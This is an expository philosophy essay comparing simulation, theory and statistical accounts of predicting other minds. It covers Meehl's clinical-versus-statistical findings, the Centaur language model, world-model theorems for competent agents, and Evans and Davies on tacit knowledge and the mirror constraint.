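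Gordon thinks looking inward is unnecessary. To find out whether you believe Neptune has rings, you think about Neptune, not your own mind. In the same way, you can become Maxi in imagination, as an actor becomes a character, and ask where the chocolate is. The answer, "in the first cupboard", is a report of what Maxi believes. Gordon also distinguishes imagining yourself in Maxi's situation from imagining being Maxi in that situation. The second may involve taking on his habits and tastes. If you do this well, the simulation can succeed even when you and Maxi would ordinarily decide differently.

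Both versions face objections. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that if Goldman were right, we should find people who can identify their own mental states but not those of others, and that there are no such people. He also argues, against Gordon, that thinking about the world may tell you what you believe but can hardly tell you what you intend or fear. Stich and Nichols object that Gordon never explains what it is to identify with someone in imagination. If it means having conscious images, people clearly often predict others without any. If it means some other mental process, Gordon needs to describe it.

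The philosopher Jane Heal's central claim in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) is that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts are about. If Maxi finds out that the oven below the cupboard has been on all afternoon, you use your knowledge of ovens and chocolate, not of psychology, to predict that he will worry about his chocolate. Heal allows that people may hold a theory containing general truths, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action. But she argues that you have to think through someone's particular beliefs yourself to work out what they will conclude or do.

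Heal supports this with a problem from artificial intelligence. Researchers have found it very hard to write rules for picking out which of a machine's many stored facts are relevant to a decision, and for recognising when an ordinary rule does not apply. A full theory of how other people think would have to solve this problem, so theory-theorists have to suppose that every child tacitly knows the solution. This is a serious difficulty for theory-theory, especially if the theory consists of strict laws. Someone who simulates other people's thinking avoids it, because anyone who can make sensible decisions already has some way of picking out the relevant facts, even if nobody can say what it is.

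These differences affect what the evidence can show. In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, Heal (2009) distinguishes two ways of understanding simulation: as a claim about how people's abilities are related, which we can assess by reflection, and as a scientific hypothesis about the underlying processes. Heal recommends the first. Gordon regards the off-line system as a plausible but inessential addition to simulation theory. Goldman's version is therefore the most directly about mechanism of the three, and the one that a pattern of errors could most clearly support or undermine.

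### Sven, Maria and two kinds of simulation

A predictor could use other abilities off-line besides decision-making. Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996), in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, give an example about inference. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta. He meets Maria, and someone tells him that she is Italian. The task is to predict what Sven will say if we ask him whether Maria likes pasta.

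If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and that Maria is Italian, nearly everyone will predict that he'll say yes when asked whether Maria likes pasta. A predictor who uses a theory has stored information about how people reason, perhaps including the rule that people who believe something about all members of a group will believe it about a new member. A predictor who uses simulation pretends to hold Sven's beliefs and uses their own reasoning to conclude that Maria likes pasta. They must then attribute that conclusion to Sven, as "Sven believes that Maria likes pasta". Without this last step, the predictor would come to believe that Maria likes pasta too, even if they knew plenty of Italians who dislike it.

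The two methods would give different answers if Sven reasoned badly. Suppose he believes that all Italians like pasta and learns only that Maria likes pasta. It does not follow that she is Italian, but some people might conclude that she is. A predictor whose theory includes this common mistake could expect Sven to make it. A simulator who reasons well would not, unless they found a way to imitate poor reasoning.

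Nichols and colleagues doubt that people usually predict behaviour by off-line simulation, but think it likely in some other cases, including one from the psychologist Paul Harris. If you had to predict which sentences other English speakers would call ungrammatical, you would probably read each sentence, notice whether it sounded wrong to you and assume that others would agree. You are very unlikely to have a second, matching grammar of English just for predicting other people.

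The word "simulation" has a different meaning in computing, which Nichols and colleagues call information-based simulation. Their example is a computer model that predicts how long a forest fire in Yellowstone will take to reach the nearest towns. The model contains equations for the effects of wind, moisture and tree density, and data on the size of the forest and the position of the towns. The computer does not reproduce the fire itself, and its prediction is only as good as its equations and data.

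Someone who predicts Maxi's behaviour could do the same thing mentally, going through his decision step by step with stored information about how children decide. This might feel like putting oneself in Maxi's place, but the predictor would be using theory. Nichols and colleagues accuse Goldman of overlooking this difference. Goldman had supported simulation theory by citing work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people answer questions about the world by running a mental model. Such a model could depend entirely on stored information.

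This contrast led Nichols and colleagues to propose a test. They called a capacity cognitively penetrable if it depends on what the person knows or doesn't know about the subject. They argued that predictions should be penetrable if they are based on a theory, but not if they are based on off-line simulation. For instance, someone with false ideas about how people reason should make mistakes about Sven if they use a theory, but not if they simulate him. By 1998, however, Nichols and Stich had accepted Heal's argument that a person's knowledge can affect off-line simulation too, and they no longer thought the test could decide between the two mechanisms.

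### Hybrid accounts

Most researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation, but they disagree about which people rely on more. Carruthers, Nichols and Stich say it is theory, while Goldman and Heal say it is simulation.

Heal divides the work according to whether one thought leads rationally to another. If you know that a friend wants sushi and thinks that she can order it by ringing a certain restaurant, you can simulate her decision to ring. If you know only that she has taken a certain drug, simulation won't tell you how she will feel, because the drug does not give her a reason to feel anything. You need information about what the drug does. (You could take it yourself, but that would not be a mental simulation.)

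Stich and Nichols divide it differently. They accept that people often use their own minds to work out what others believe. To predict what a colleague will say if asked who runs the university, for example, you recall the name yourself and assume that your colleague knows it too. But you still have to predict the behaviour from the belief, and you could use a theory for that. In Sven's case, you might simulate his inference that Maria likes pasta and then apply a rule that people usually answer questions by saying what they believe. If Sven says no, either step could be at fault, because he may not have drawn the inference, or he may have drawn it and lied.

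Even a simple use of theory may depend partly on simulation. Suppose you know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. When he finds one, you can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But if the dollar fell out of his sick grandmother's purse, you would hesitate to infer this, although you have probably never learned a rule about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people notice exceptions like this by imagining themselves in the other person's situation.

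In other hybrid accounts, the method depends on the evidence available. When Huntington's disease damages people's ability to feel disgust, they also have difficulty recognising it in other people's faces. However, they still know what disgust is and can recognise it from other visual evidence. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people normally identify disgust in a face by simulating it, but can use general knowledge when they have other clues.

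The balance could also change as the predictor learns. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should start by simulating that agent with its own reasoning, then keep updating its model from experience. Its mistakes would at first come mainly from differences between its own reasoning and the other agent's, and later increasingly from errors or gaps in the learned model.

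## Predicting people from statistical regularities

Someone whose neighbour leaves for work at eight every morning can predict that the neighbour will do so tomorrow, without simulating the neighbour's thinking or having a theory about it. This is statistical prediction, in which the predictor uses regularities between situations and behaviour and has no built-in terms such as "belief" or "desire".

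### From frequency tables to trained networks

A frequency table records how often people did something in each kind of situation. Suppose a researcher watches 100 people come back for an object that someone moved while they were out, and 88 go to where they left it. The table then gives Maxi an 88% chance of opening the first cupboard. But the table needs a row for every combination of facts about the situation, and with 20 yes-or-no facts, most rows would have no recorded cases.

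Regression avoids this problem by giving each fact a weight that applies in every situation. In logistic regression, the predictor adds up the weights of the facts that hold and turns the total, s, into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the total starts at 2, seeing the move subtracts 4, and having a good memory adds 1. Someone with an ordinary memory who missed the move has a total of 2, which gives an 88% chance of going to the original place. With a good memory, the chance is 95%. For people who saw the move, the formula gives 12% with an ordinary memory and 27% with a good one, although a good memory should make them less likely to go to the original place. The error arises because the formula has only one weight for memory, so a good memory always raises the predicted chance. A statistician could add a weight for the combination of the two facts, but would first have to recognise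 that the combination matters.

A neural network can find such combinations during training. It passes the input through layers of simple calculations, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives high probabilities to what people in the data did. Language models learn from text in a similar way. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains that they compute a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. To predict the next word in a story about Maxi, a model often has to predict what Maxi will do.

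Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a network's middle layers represent. Some of them could come to track what a character has seen, or even what the character believes. The word "statistical" therefore describes how people built a predictor but doesn't specify what it contains after training.

### Meehl on clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared human judgement with statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* defines the two methods. In the clinical method, people think about the facts informally and perhaps discuss them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction.

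Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) begin *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* with a typical subject, parole. In Pennsylvania, a board considered many prisoners for release after they had served half of their maximum sentence. A board member might try to work out what a prisoner wants and intends, while an equation might only add up points for age and previous convictions.

In 1954, Meehl found about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of equations, and the results strongly favoured the equations. Later studies had similar results. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a review of this research, found that the equations' advantage did not depend on the task or the judges' experience. The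 clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews, which is surprising because understanding other minds ought to help most in an interview.

However, Meehl compared only ways of combining data, not theory of mind with statistics. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, stress his distinction between gathering data and combining them. In one early study, on the outcome of shock therapy, the equation did much better than the psychiatric staff, but the "facts" in it were vague impressions of the kind that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work. An equation can thus use someone's judgement that a patient is afraid or wants to recover. The studies show that people are bad at weighing such judgements against each other.

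Recht (2025) argues that the conditions of the contest also make statistical rules win almost by definition, because Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and researchers score the predictions only on average. Suppose 70 out of every 100 prisoners with a certain record stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. A board that tries to pick out the 30 failures, but has no useful information beyond the record, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To beat the rule, the board needs to know something that the record leaves out. By contrast, when you predict what a friend will say when you tell them some bad news, you have no short list of outcomes and no file of similar cases.

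### Habits, traits and stereotypes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that people hardly ever use statistics in daily life. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional strategy, which is to treat someone as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and predict that they will act accordingly. He writes that people use this strategy "all the time", and so effortlessly that they overlook it.

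In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that people often predict each other from habits, traits, stereotypes and what is normal in a situation, without considering anyone's beliefs. You expect your neighbour to leave at eight because that is the neighbour's habit. You expect a generous friend to offer to pay for lunch, and a waiter you have never met to bring you a menu. Andrews calls this view pluralistic folk psychology because it treats attributing beliefs and desires as one method among several. On this view, people need to attribute beliefs and desires mainly to explain behaviour that surprises them, such as a waiter sitting down at their table.

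A defender of Dennett could reply that these predictions tacitly involve mental states. Describing a friend as generous partly means saying that the friend wants to help others, and waiters bring menus because they believe that customers want to eat. The point about generosity is fair, and it makes traits a doubtful example of prediction without mental terms. The point about waiters is weaker. Their beliefs explain why the regularity exists, but a customer can rely on it without knowing the explanation.

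A customer who thinks about the waiter's beliefs and a customer who relies on a stereotype of waiters will both expect a menu, so observing an ordinary lunch cannot reveal which method each customer is using.

### Clouds, forecasts and umbrellas

Suppose Anna takes an umbrella to work whenever the radio forecast is for rain, and never otherwise. Over 100 recorded days, the sky was cloudy on the 40 days with a rain forecast and clear on the 60 with a dry one. One predictor looks at the sky and predicts an umbrella if it is cloudy. Another reasons that Anna believes the forecast and wants to stay dry. Both are right on all 100 days.

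An experimenter now replaces the forecast with a coin flip, so that the radio says "rain" for heads and "dry" for tails. Anna does not know this and does not look outside before leaving.

| Sky | Radio | Does Anna take an umbrella? | Cloud predictor | Belief predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Rain | Yes | Right | Right |
| Cloudy | Dry | No | Wrong | Right |
| Clear | Rain | Yes | Wrong | Right |
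| Clear | Dry | No | Right | Right |

Heads and tails are equally likely whatever the sky looks like, so the cloud predictor's accuracy falls to about 50%, while the belief predictor's stays at 100%.

More records of the same kind could not have revealed this weakness. Suppose a regression predicts umbrella use from w₁ × clouds + w₂ × forecast, where each fact counts as 1 or 0. Because clouds and forecast always agree, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The regression could put all the weight on the clouds, all of it on the forecast, or half on each, and another 10,000 ordinary days would not show which is right. The experimenter revealed the weakness by changing the forecast independently of the weather, which researchers call an intervention.

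But the coin flip does not show that the successful predictor uses beliefs, because a table containing only the rule "if the radio says rain, Anna takes an umbrella" would also stay at 100%. To distinguish this table from the belief predictor, the experimenter has to break the link between the forecast and what Anna believes, for example by having a colleague tell her that the radio is repeating yesterday's forecast. The table would still predict an umbrella whenever the radio said rain, while the belief predictor could adjust immediately if it had the right information about how people change their minds.

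Someone could then add the colleague's remarks to the table, and do the same for every new test, but the table would soon grow large. If Anna might come to expect rain in ten ways, and does ten things when she expects it, such as bringing in the washing, a table that links each cause directly to each action needs 100 entries. A predictor needs only 20 if it links the ten causes to a single internal state, which functions as a belief whether or not anyone calls it one, and links that state to the ten actions.

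### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, people learned which trees grow best in two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they won. Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained to predict the words that recorded people's choices.

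Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better: a model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64% would score about 0.44, and one that always gave it 57% would score about 0.56. Psychologists had designed the specialised models in the table for particular kinds of task.

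| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar kind of task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other rows cover experiments missing from Psych-101, so a simple table of past choices could not have made those predictions. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The three-option task was a gambling game, and Psych-101 included games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Psych-101 also contained no studies of logical reasoning.

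Centaur's pattern of failure also resembled the human one. In an earlier study, people had tried to predict how other players would act in economic games, where some players were human and others were artificial agents with matching statistics. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur as a participant, it predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with only 35%, much as the real participants had. Centaur had been trained to reproduce people's choices, including their wrong ones, so some shared errors would be expected whatever mechanism it used. This weakens the argument from error, which might otherwise suggest a shared mechanism.

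Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'. Part of this came from allowing for differences between people and experiments. The researchers measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, rather than how long it took, and relied on a known law that people take longer when the choice is more uncertain. The result is further evidence that Centaur predicts well, but it does not show whether Centaur takes the same steps as a person.

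The researchers' case study shows that a good fit reveals little about mechanism. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. The researchers examined choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler rule did not, and arrived at a formula that averages two rules of thumb, choosing the product with more good ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. On a measure where lower is better, this one-line formula scored 71.7 and Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights, scored 72.5, so the two predicted the same people about equally well.

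Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand the experiments at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
- They removed everything except the list of the person's choices.

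Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or was told to output J. It beat them on two tasks when it was given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch, and does not truly understand the instructions.

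The order to output J is a poor test of understanding. The people in the experiments never received it, and the text still included their earlier choices. If someone had already pressed several other keys, a good predictor of that person had good reason to ignore the order. The test with the bare list of choices is much more informative. A list of letters contains nothing about trees, gardens or points, so nobody could use it to work out what a participant believed about them. At least on those two tasks, Centaur could beat the specialised models without that information. But it did significantly better with the full text on all four tasks, so it also used something besides the order of the choices.

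The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for situations in which Centaur would behave differently from people. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Both results are failures of prediction, because no person behaves like that. The digit result also suggests that Centaur has no counterpart to the limit on human short-term memory, even though it matches people closely on tasks where that limit has little effect. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently.

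The dispute is partly about what Binz and colleagues claimed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises them for treating a model's ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, say that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". But they note that the first draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published paper was more cautious. In the published version, Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory, and the tests with altered instructions do not refute that claim.

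For some purposes, the mechanism may not matter. Musslick (2025) compares the idea of a reliable simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has sped up research in chemistry. Psychologists could try an experiment on the simulation before recruiting people. However, they would mostly want to try new experiments, where a predictor that relies on shortcuts is most likely to fail.

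### Dennett's Martians

Centaur's training data are full of words like "want" and "think". Dennett considers a more extreme predictor that uses no mental terms. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick, he imagines Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would see a stockbroker placing an order as a cloud of particles, and could calculate days ahead which figures the stock exchange will report.

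Nozick meant this as an objection to Dennett, who holds that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in detail. The Martians don't need that strategy, so we would seem to have beliefs from our point of view but not from theirs. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes this as the objection that the strategy is relative to the observer.

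Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose the stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians do not notice what all these events have in common, which Dennett calls a "real pattern".

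He illustrates this with a prediction contest. A Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says, "You're coming home early?" and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine, because the boss is coming to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle involved, including those of another car that the husband narrowly avoids at a crossroads. The human's ability to get the right answer from one side of a telephone call looks like magic to the Martian.

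The contest is an example of identical outputs from very different mechanisms, and Dennett agrees that the Martian's predictions are perfect. The Martian is arguably not missing anything that matters, since it could also recalculate correctly what would have happened had the broker used a different phone. But it can do without the pattern only because it has unlimited information and computing power. Any predictor with ordinary limits must treat the many ways of placing an order as the same thing, as the human does, or it will never finish. This is also why a statistical predictor might develop something like a category of beliefs without anyone having built it in.

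Dennett then argues that versatile behaviour limits what can be inside a system. A thermostat has a state that we might jokingly call a belief that the room is cold, but the same device could control the level of water in a tank. If we give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its internal organisation has to fit its surroundings more and more closely, until it would work almost nowhere else. At that point, Dennett says, it is natural to say that the device contains a representation of its environment.

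### What a competent agent must contain

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved more exact versions of this idea. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, which can be a prediction, and measure its regret, the difference between its average payoff and the best possible one. They prove that if the regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions on the agent's environment, the agent's decisions contain an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

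The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella on 10% of the days when the radio says dry. A researcher tells an ideal predictor that, on a randomly chosen fraction r of those days, someone will make her take one anyway. The chance that she has an umbrella is then

r + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.9r.

This passes one half when r is about 0.44, so the predictor will switch from "no umbrella" to "umbrella" there. Anyone who sees where it switches can work backwards to the original 10%, even though the predictor only answered yes or no. Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover the direction of the causes as well as the probabilities. A researcher could identify the cloud predictor by altering the forecast, because its answers would not change.

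Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act on their environment to reach goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, a researcher can then work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

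√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here too, the researcher offers the agent a series of choices. If an action works 80% of the time, the chance that it works at most seven times in ten is 32%, and the chance that it works at most eight times is 62%. A good agent will therefore choose "more than seven" over "at most seven", but "at most eight" over "more than eight". From these choices, the researcher can infer that the probability is near 0.8. If the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, this estimate is within 19 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and within 6 points for goals of 101 steps.

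The result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals one step away. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the probabilities, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to work.

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does well | One decision, after interventions on any part of the environment | Goals with many steps |
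| Effect of the agent on its environment | None | Its actions change the state |
| What the agent observes | Possibly only a part | Everything |
| The environment | Variables with finitely many values, including every shared cause; changes to it can change the best decision | Finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with fixed probabilities |
| What a researcher can recover | The causes of the payoff and their probabilities | The probability that each action leads from one state to another |

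Richens and Everitt's result also has rare exceptions, in which the numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

The "environment" in Richens and Everitt's theorem could include other minds, because its variables can be anything with causes and effects, and Anna's belief that it will rain has both. If a predictor remained accurate after interventions on Anna's belief as well as on the forecast, its answers would have to encode how the forecast affects her belief and how her belief affects what she carries. But the theorem also applies to a description that leaves out the belief and links the forecast directly to the umbrella. An agent that has only faced changes to the clouds and the forecast might contain nothing more than that link. An experimenter also can't set someone's belief directly. They have to tell or show the person something, and a predictor could use that observable event instead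 of the belief.

The theorem about goals does not cover other minds as it stands, because its agent observes everything, whereas beliefs are hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. The assumption of fixed probabilities is also a problem, since people learn and respond to what the agent does. According to *MetaMind* (2026), this is why models that work for a single agent fail when there are several, and a reliable predictor must infer the others' goals and beliefs. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly observes that simple prediction treats the effects of a partner's behaviour as noise. Counting everything in the other person's head as part of the state could in principle restore fixed probabilities, but it would make the state even harder to observe.

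Two later papers drop the assumption that the agent observes everything but still assume fixed probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains that different hidden processes can produce the same observations on every goal up to a given length, so the process cannot be identified from the agent's success. Nayebi proves instead that an agent's memory must distinguish two histories whenever they call for different confident predictions.

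Suppose Maxi goes to the first cupboard 90% of the time if he didn't see the chocolate being moved, and 10% of the time if he did. In both cases, the predictor now sees him in the kitchen and the chocolate in the second cupboard. If its memory is also the same in both, it must make the same prediction, and if the cases are equally common it will be right half the time instead of 90% of the time. A good predictor therefore has to remember something that depends on whether Maxi saw the move. This could be a representation of Maxi's belief, or just a record of whether he was in the room.

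Nayebi also proves that if two agents both do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must draw the same distinctions between histories. One agent's memory is then a relabelled version of the other's. Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting an inference from matching outputs to a shared mechanism. But it covers only what the agents remember, and they may use different steps to get from their memories to their predictions. It also depends on the tests, because Nayebi shows that simple bets cannot always reveal differences in the probabilities behind them. Two predictors may both bet on the first cupboard when one puts the chance at 60% and the other at 90%. To detect the difference, a researcher would need each predictor to compare its bet with lotteries of known odds.

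Richens and colleagues extract their world model from the agent's choices alone, so any two agents that always make the same choices contain the same model in their sense. This is true even if one agent plans its actions and the other is a lookup table that stores the right action for every goal and history. They acknowledge that they have proved only that the model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

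## What makes two mechanisms different when their outputs match

If a planner and a lookup table always produce the same outputs, we cannot use those outputs to tell their mechanisms apart and need another standard. Philosophers developed the most influential one while arguing about grammar.

### Quine's challenge

Two sets of rules can produce exactly the same sentences. One grammar of English might build "Maxi wants chocolate" by joining "wants" to "chocolate" and then adding "Maxi". Another might join "Maxi" to "wants" first and then add "chocolate". If both grammars allow the same sentences, nothing that speakers say or accept as correct is evidence for one over the other.

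In the early 1970s, the philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for linguists who believed that speakers unconsciously follow a particular grammar. Quine distinguished rules that merely fit a person's behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule clearly guides someone who can state it, such as a foreign student who has just learned it from a textbook. But most native speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar, and two different grammars can fit everything they say. Linguists who believe that speakers follow only one of these grammars must therefore explain what makes it the one that guides them.

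Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, draws two requirements from this kind of challenge. Anyone who explains an ability by tacit knowledge must show that the person really has the knowledge and does not just behave as if they had it, and that the person uses the theory attributed to them rather than a different one with the same consequences. Theory-theorists cannot ignore these requirements, because they usually defend their view by comparing folk psychology to grammar.

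### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered the challenge in 1981 with a tiny invented language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) examines it in detail. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a refers to John, b to Harry, F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", then Fa means that John is bald and Gb means that Harry is happy.

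One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the 20 words, and the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts. Both theories give the same meaning for each sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 sentences could be using either.

Evans proposed distinguishing the mechanisms by how many separate internal states cause the speaker's understanding. A speaker who tacitly knows the word-by-word theory has twenty such states, one for each word. Two of these states explain how the speaker understands any given sentence, and each helps to explain ten sentences. A speaker who knows the list has 100 states, one for each sentence.

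Suppose both speakers would pass every test of comprehension, and then an injury destroys one state in each. The speaker with the list loses a single sentence, perhaps Fa, and still understands Ga and Fb. If the speaker with word states loses the state for a, they no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John and have 90 left. If they also lose the state for F, they lose another nine sentences and have 81 left.

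They would also have learned the language differently. Someone who can analyse sentences into words and has learned Fa, Fb and Ga can work out what Gb means without having heard it. After learning the 19 sentences that contain a or F, this speaker could understand the other 81. The speaker with the list would have to learn all 100 one by one.

Evans thought that a good account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter, and that patterns of learning and loss would be strong evidence in the meantime. Wright objects that this gets the order wrong, because we would use those same patterns to decide which account of the brain to accept. This seems right, since a brain scan does not show where one state stops and the next begins.

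Evans's reasoning also applies to predictors of behaviour, such as the two that predict what Anna does when she expects rain. One uses a table of 100 entries, and the other uses 20 links through a single internal state. Suppose each loses one link from the radio forecast. The table stops predicting that Anna will take an umbrella when the radio forecasts rain, but still predicts that she will bring in the washing. The other predictor can no longer use the forecast to predict any of the ten actions.

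Evans did not think these states were beliefs. If you believe a substance is poisonous, you can avoid it, warn your family about it or give it to an enemy, depending on what else you believe and want. A rat that once fell ill after eating the substance simply avoids it. A speaker's state for the name a is more like the rat's, because the speaker uses it only to understand and produce sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) concludes that the speaker's state is not any form of knowledge. Such a state is still part of a mechanism, and a computer could have one too.

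### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

The word-by-word theory has twenty-one axioms. One is a rule for combining words, under which a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the thing named. Wright points out that Evans required only twenty states. Evans defined the state for a name by how the speaker responds when the name appears with a predicate they understand, and the state for a predicate in a similar way. A speaker with all twenty states can therefore combine words, and needs no separate state for the rule. Wright objects that the theory would be useless without the rule, so Evans has not explained what it is to know the whole theory.

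A third theory builds the rule into the predicates. Its axiom for F is that a sentence made of F and a name is true if the thing named is bald. This theory has twenty axioms, so it fits Evans's twenty states better. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's answer into a general account of tacit knowledge, argued that evidence could distinguish even these two theories, because a speaker would revise them differently.

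Suppose the speaker discovers that sentences in this language describe the past, so that Fa means that John used to be bald. The table compares how each theory would handle this and other changes.

| | 100 axioms | 20 axioms | 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences lost with one axiom | 1 | 10 | 10, or all 100 if it is the combining rule |
| Axioms to revise if a turns out to refer to Jim | 10 | 1 | 1 |
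| Axioms to revise if all sentences are about the past | 100 | 10 | 1 |

A speaker who hears a few examples about the past and immediately reinterprets all 100 sentences probably has a single state for the combining rule. One who reinterprets only the sentences with the predicates in those examples probably has the rule built into each predicate. (A clever speaker with twenty states might notice the pattern and revise all ten predicates deliberately, so the evidence would not be conclusive.)

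Davies's general criterion is roughly that a part of a system embodies tacit knowledge of a rule if it plays the same role in causing the system's conclusions as the rule plays in deriving them. If two conclusions are derived using the same rule, the same part must help cause both. Philosophers call this the mirror constraint because the causes have to mirror the logic.

Robins explains the difference with Davies's example of reading aloud. A reader might have memorised the pronunciation of "dancer", "delusional" and "doctrinarian" separately, or might have one state that produces the d sound for all of them. Psychologists can investigate such states by asking people to read invented words, which nobody can have memorised. With words like "gebic" and "gebful", people's choice of a hard or soft g depends partly on the rest of the word, which a tacit rule based only on the next letter would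 not account for.

However, a pattern of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a counterexample from Davies. A speaker has memorised all 100 sentences separately and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive, supplied along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences about John, just like a speaker who has lost the state for a. But this speaker lost them because they shared a supply line, and the meaning of a played no part.

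The difference shows when the speaker revises a belief. If the speaker finds out that Fa is about Jim, only one cell changes, and the speaker still thinks that Ga is about John. Davies concludes that the causes must be sensitive to the information in the states, as well as match the shape of the theory. The blog post discusses whether someone could invent a similar counterexample for revision. A device that correctly rewrote the other nine cells in a row whenever one changed would have to identify what the new sentence implied about a and apply it to nine different predicates. It would then be doing what a state for the name a does, so it is doubtful that the device would be a counterexample.

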